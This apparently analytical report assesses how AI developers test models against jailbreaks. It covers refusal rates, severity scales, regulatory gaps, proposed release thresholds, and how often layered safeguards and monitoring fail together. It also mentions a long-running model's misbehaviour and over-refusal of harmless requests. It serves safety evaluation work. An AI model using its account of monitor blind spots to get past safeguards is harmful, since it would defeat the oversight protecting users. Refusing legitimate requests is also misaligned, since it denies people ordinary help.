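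The tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September, do more to address this problem. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI reports one refusal rate for both halves together, but Astra's failure rate on the held-out half can be at most double the overall failure rate, which would happen if every failure fell in that half.

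| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest possible rate for Astra on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

*Share of adversarial prompts for which the model refused to give unsafe help.*

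Even the worst case is good, so the training seems to work against attackers other than the one it used. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less fair because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat models of its generation.

Astra also improved on the adaptive multi-turn test, where the attackers were held out too and, according to OpenAI, "quite different" from those in training. This result is more relevant to escalation. The Astra card explains that the attacker's budget in this test is a number of attempts, and that the model has to avoid giving unsafe help in all of them. The card doesn't state how many turns an attempt can take.

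In tests of the whole system, earlier jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no successful exploits on an exploit-writing benchmark. This is a gain, since known attacks are easy to vary. However, OpenAI's search for new techniques still found jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations for them.

The four private companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. However, the card's red-teaming section reports no testing round by the UK institute, which had succeeded every time against GPT-5.6. The other testers' result would be stronger evidence of safety if the institute had also tried and failed.

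### An acceptable failure rate

The GPT-5.6 card has numerical thresholds for what the model can do. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, a score of 54% would match a strong human expert and count towards a higher risk level. The card has no such threshold for its jailbreak results, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

The release of Claude Fable 5 showed what can happen without an agreed standard for evaluating jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. AI Frontiers reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access within days of the launch. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic later said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate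 or respond to jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with industry partners, and OpenAI is also working with partners on a common rating. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
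- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

On the last score, a jailbreak gets a zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, but it can also get a zero because a trusted tester has kept it secret. A jailbreak that a tester found in an afternoon could therefore score zero, even though someone else might find it just as quickly.

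Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the scale, so this statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, High.

A developer could make a severity scale part of a release standard by setting a severity limit and an amount of testing. For example, it might promise to delay a release if outside testers found a jailbreak rated High within 200 hours. Anyone could then check whether the developer had kept its promise.

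### What outside bodies ask for

Official requirements leave most of this to the developer. The US standards agency NIST calls for adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be tested for robustness and cybersecurity from December 2027. Conley and Chang reviewed these texts in May 2026 as part of their study for Cisco and found that none specifies whether to test single messages or conversations, or how to break results down by attack strategy. A developer could apparently satisfy them without testing gradual escalation.

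Anthropic uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The evaluators test versions of a model with and without harmlessness training, and their findings contribute to the decision to launch. This gives some support to the premise about the testers' ability, but Anthropic's description includes no minimum number of turns or required coverage.

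The AILuminate safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, covers 12 hazard categories with over 43,000 prompts, but Conley and Chang point out that it uses only single turns. MLCommons has also developed a jailbreak benchmark, which its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents as a repeatable way to measure the gap between a system's baseline safety and its security in real use. That gap shows how much attacks weaken a system, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

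### Cisco's release thresholds

Conley and Chang propose actual numbers. They recommend three practices:

1. Publish the attack success rate for each of five multi-turn strategies with every release.
2. Hold a release for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points on any of the three most effective single-turn attack techniques or the three weakest content types.
3. Review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

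Unlike the official texts, the first practice sets a minimum coverage of strategies. None of the three sets a number of turns.

The 15-point rule measures how much a model's single-turn and multi-turn results differ, not how dangerous the model is. In Cisco's own results, it flags Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models at 7.89%, because its single-turn rate was much higher. It passes Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was 16.20%, and would also pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. The rule can help find results that need an explanation, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release.

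The 3-point rule applies only to single-turn results, so a model could get much worse at handling escalation without triggering it. The rule may also trigger too often. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because this exceeds the widest margin of error for a whole model, 2.11 points with 2,006 prompts. But the rule applies to individual techniques and content types, which have fewer prompts. Suppose a technique has 100 prompts and succeeds 27% of the time against both releases. If each release gets a new sample of prompts, chance alone will produce a rise of more than 3 points roughly 30% of the time. With six such checks, most releases would need a review even if nothing had changed. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise, but developers could then train on them.

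### The case for layered safeguards

Developers can reply that no single test has to support the whole safety claim. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. It uses classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users.

A jailbreak of the bare model doesn't by itself show that a product is dangerous, because the product may have other layers of protection. But the safety claim then depends on how often the layers fail together, which testing each layer separately doesn't show. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the time. On a different and deliberately hard set, OpenAI's monitoring missed 19.4% of high-risk cyber activity. If both rates applied to the same attacks, the share that got past both layers would depend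 on how much the failures overlapped.

| How the failures overlap | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| The monitoring catches everything the model lets through | 0% |
| The two layers fail independently | 8% |
| The monitoring misses only attacks that also beat the model | 19.4% |

The UK institute's universal jailbreaks suggest that the failures do overlap, since one technique could get past several layers at once.

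Monitoring also has to act before the harm is done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub, the company quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Similarly, banning an account doesn't take back an answer the user has already read. The case for monitoring is therefore stronger when an expert's attack takes hundreds of turns than when someone needs only one reply.

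Evaluators can test directly whether a deployed system's safeguards catch the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new monitoring added. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, though it gave no counts. To test escalation, evaluators could replay attacks known to beat the model without safeguards and record what each attacker obtained before a safeguard stopped the attack.

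### Weaker claims that testing can support

Some useful claims need far fewer premises than the claim that a deployed system is safe.

The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists. One conversation is enough if the evaluator checks the harmful reply and names the model version and the safeguards that were running. The tests don't have to be representative, and it doesn't matter how many other attacks failed. The institute's findings establish that failures existed in the versions of GPT-5.6 it tested, but not that the same jailbreaks worked after OpenAI's fixes.

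Evaluators can also show that one version is better than another under equal conditions. Most differences between the test and real use then affect both versions, though the comparison is still unfair if the attacks were designed for only one of them. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. This supports a claim that Astra's system was better at refusing harmful biology requests in this test, but it also blocked more legitimate use, allowing 95.3% of harmless requests compared with 99% for Sol. OpenAI similarly notes that GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

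A third claim is that finding a failure took a stated amount of effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Recording only whether each model was broken would miss this progress.

However, the time one tester takes to succeed is a very imprecise estimate of the average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour and a tester succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from under two hours to over 200. Results from several independent teams would narrow this interval a lot, but their times mean little unless the evaluator also reports the teams' skills and access.

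The amount of effort testers put in doesn't measure how much an attacker needs. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours for automated searches on GPT-5.6, yet the institute often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak. GPU-hour totals may also not be comparable between models. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure covers one part of the work and counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it.
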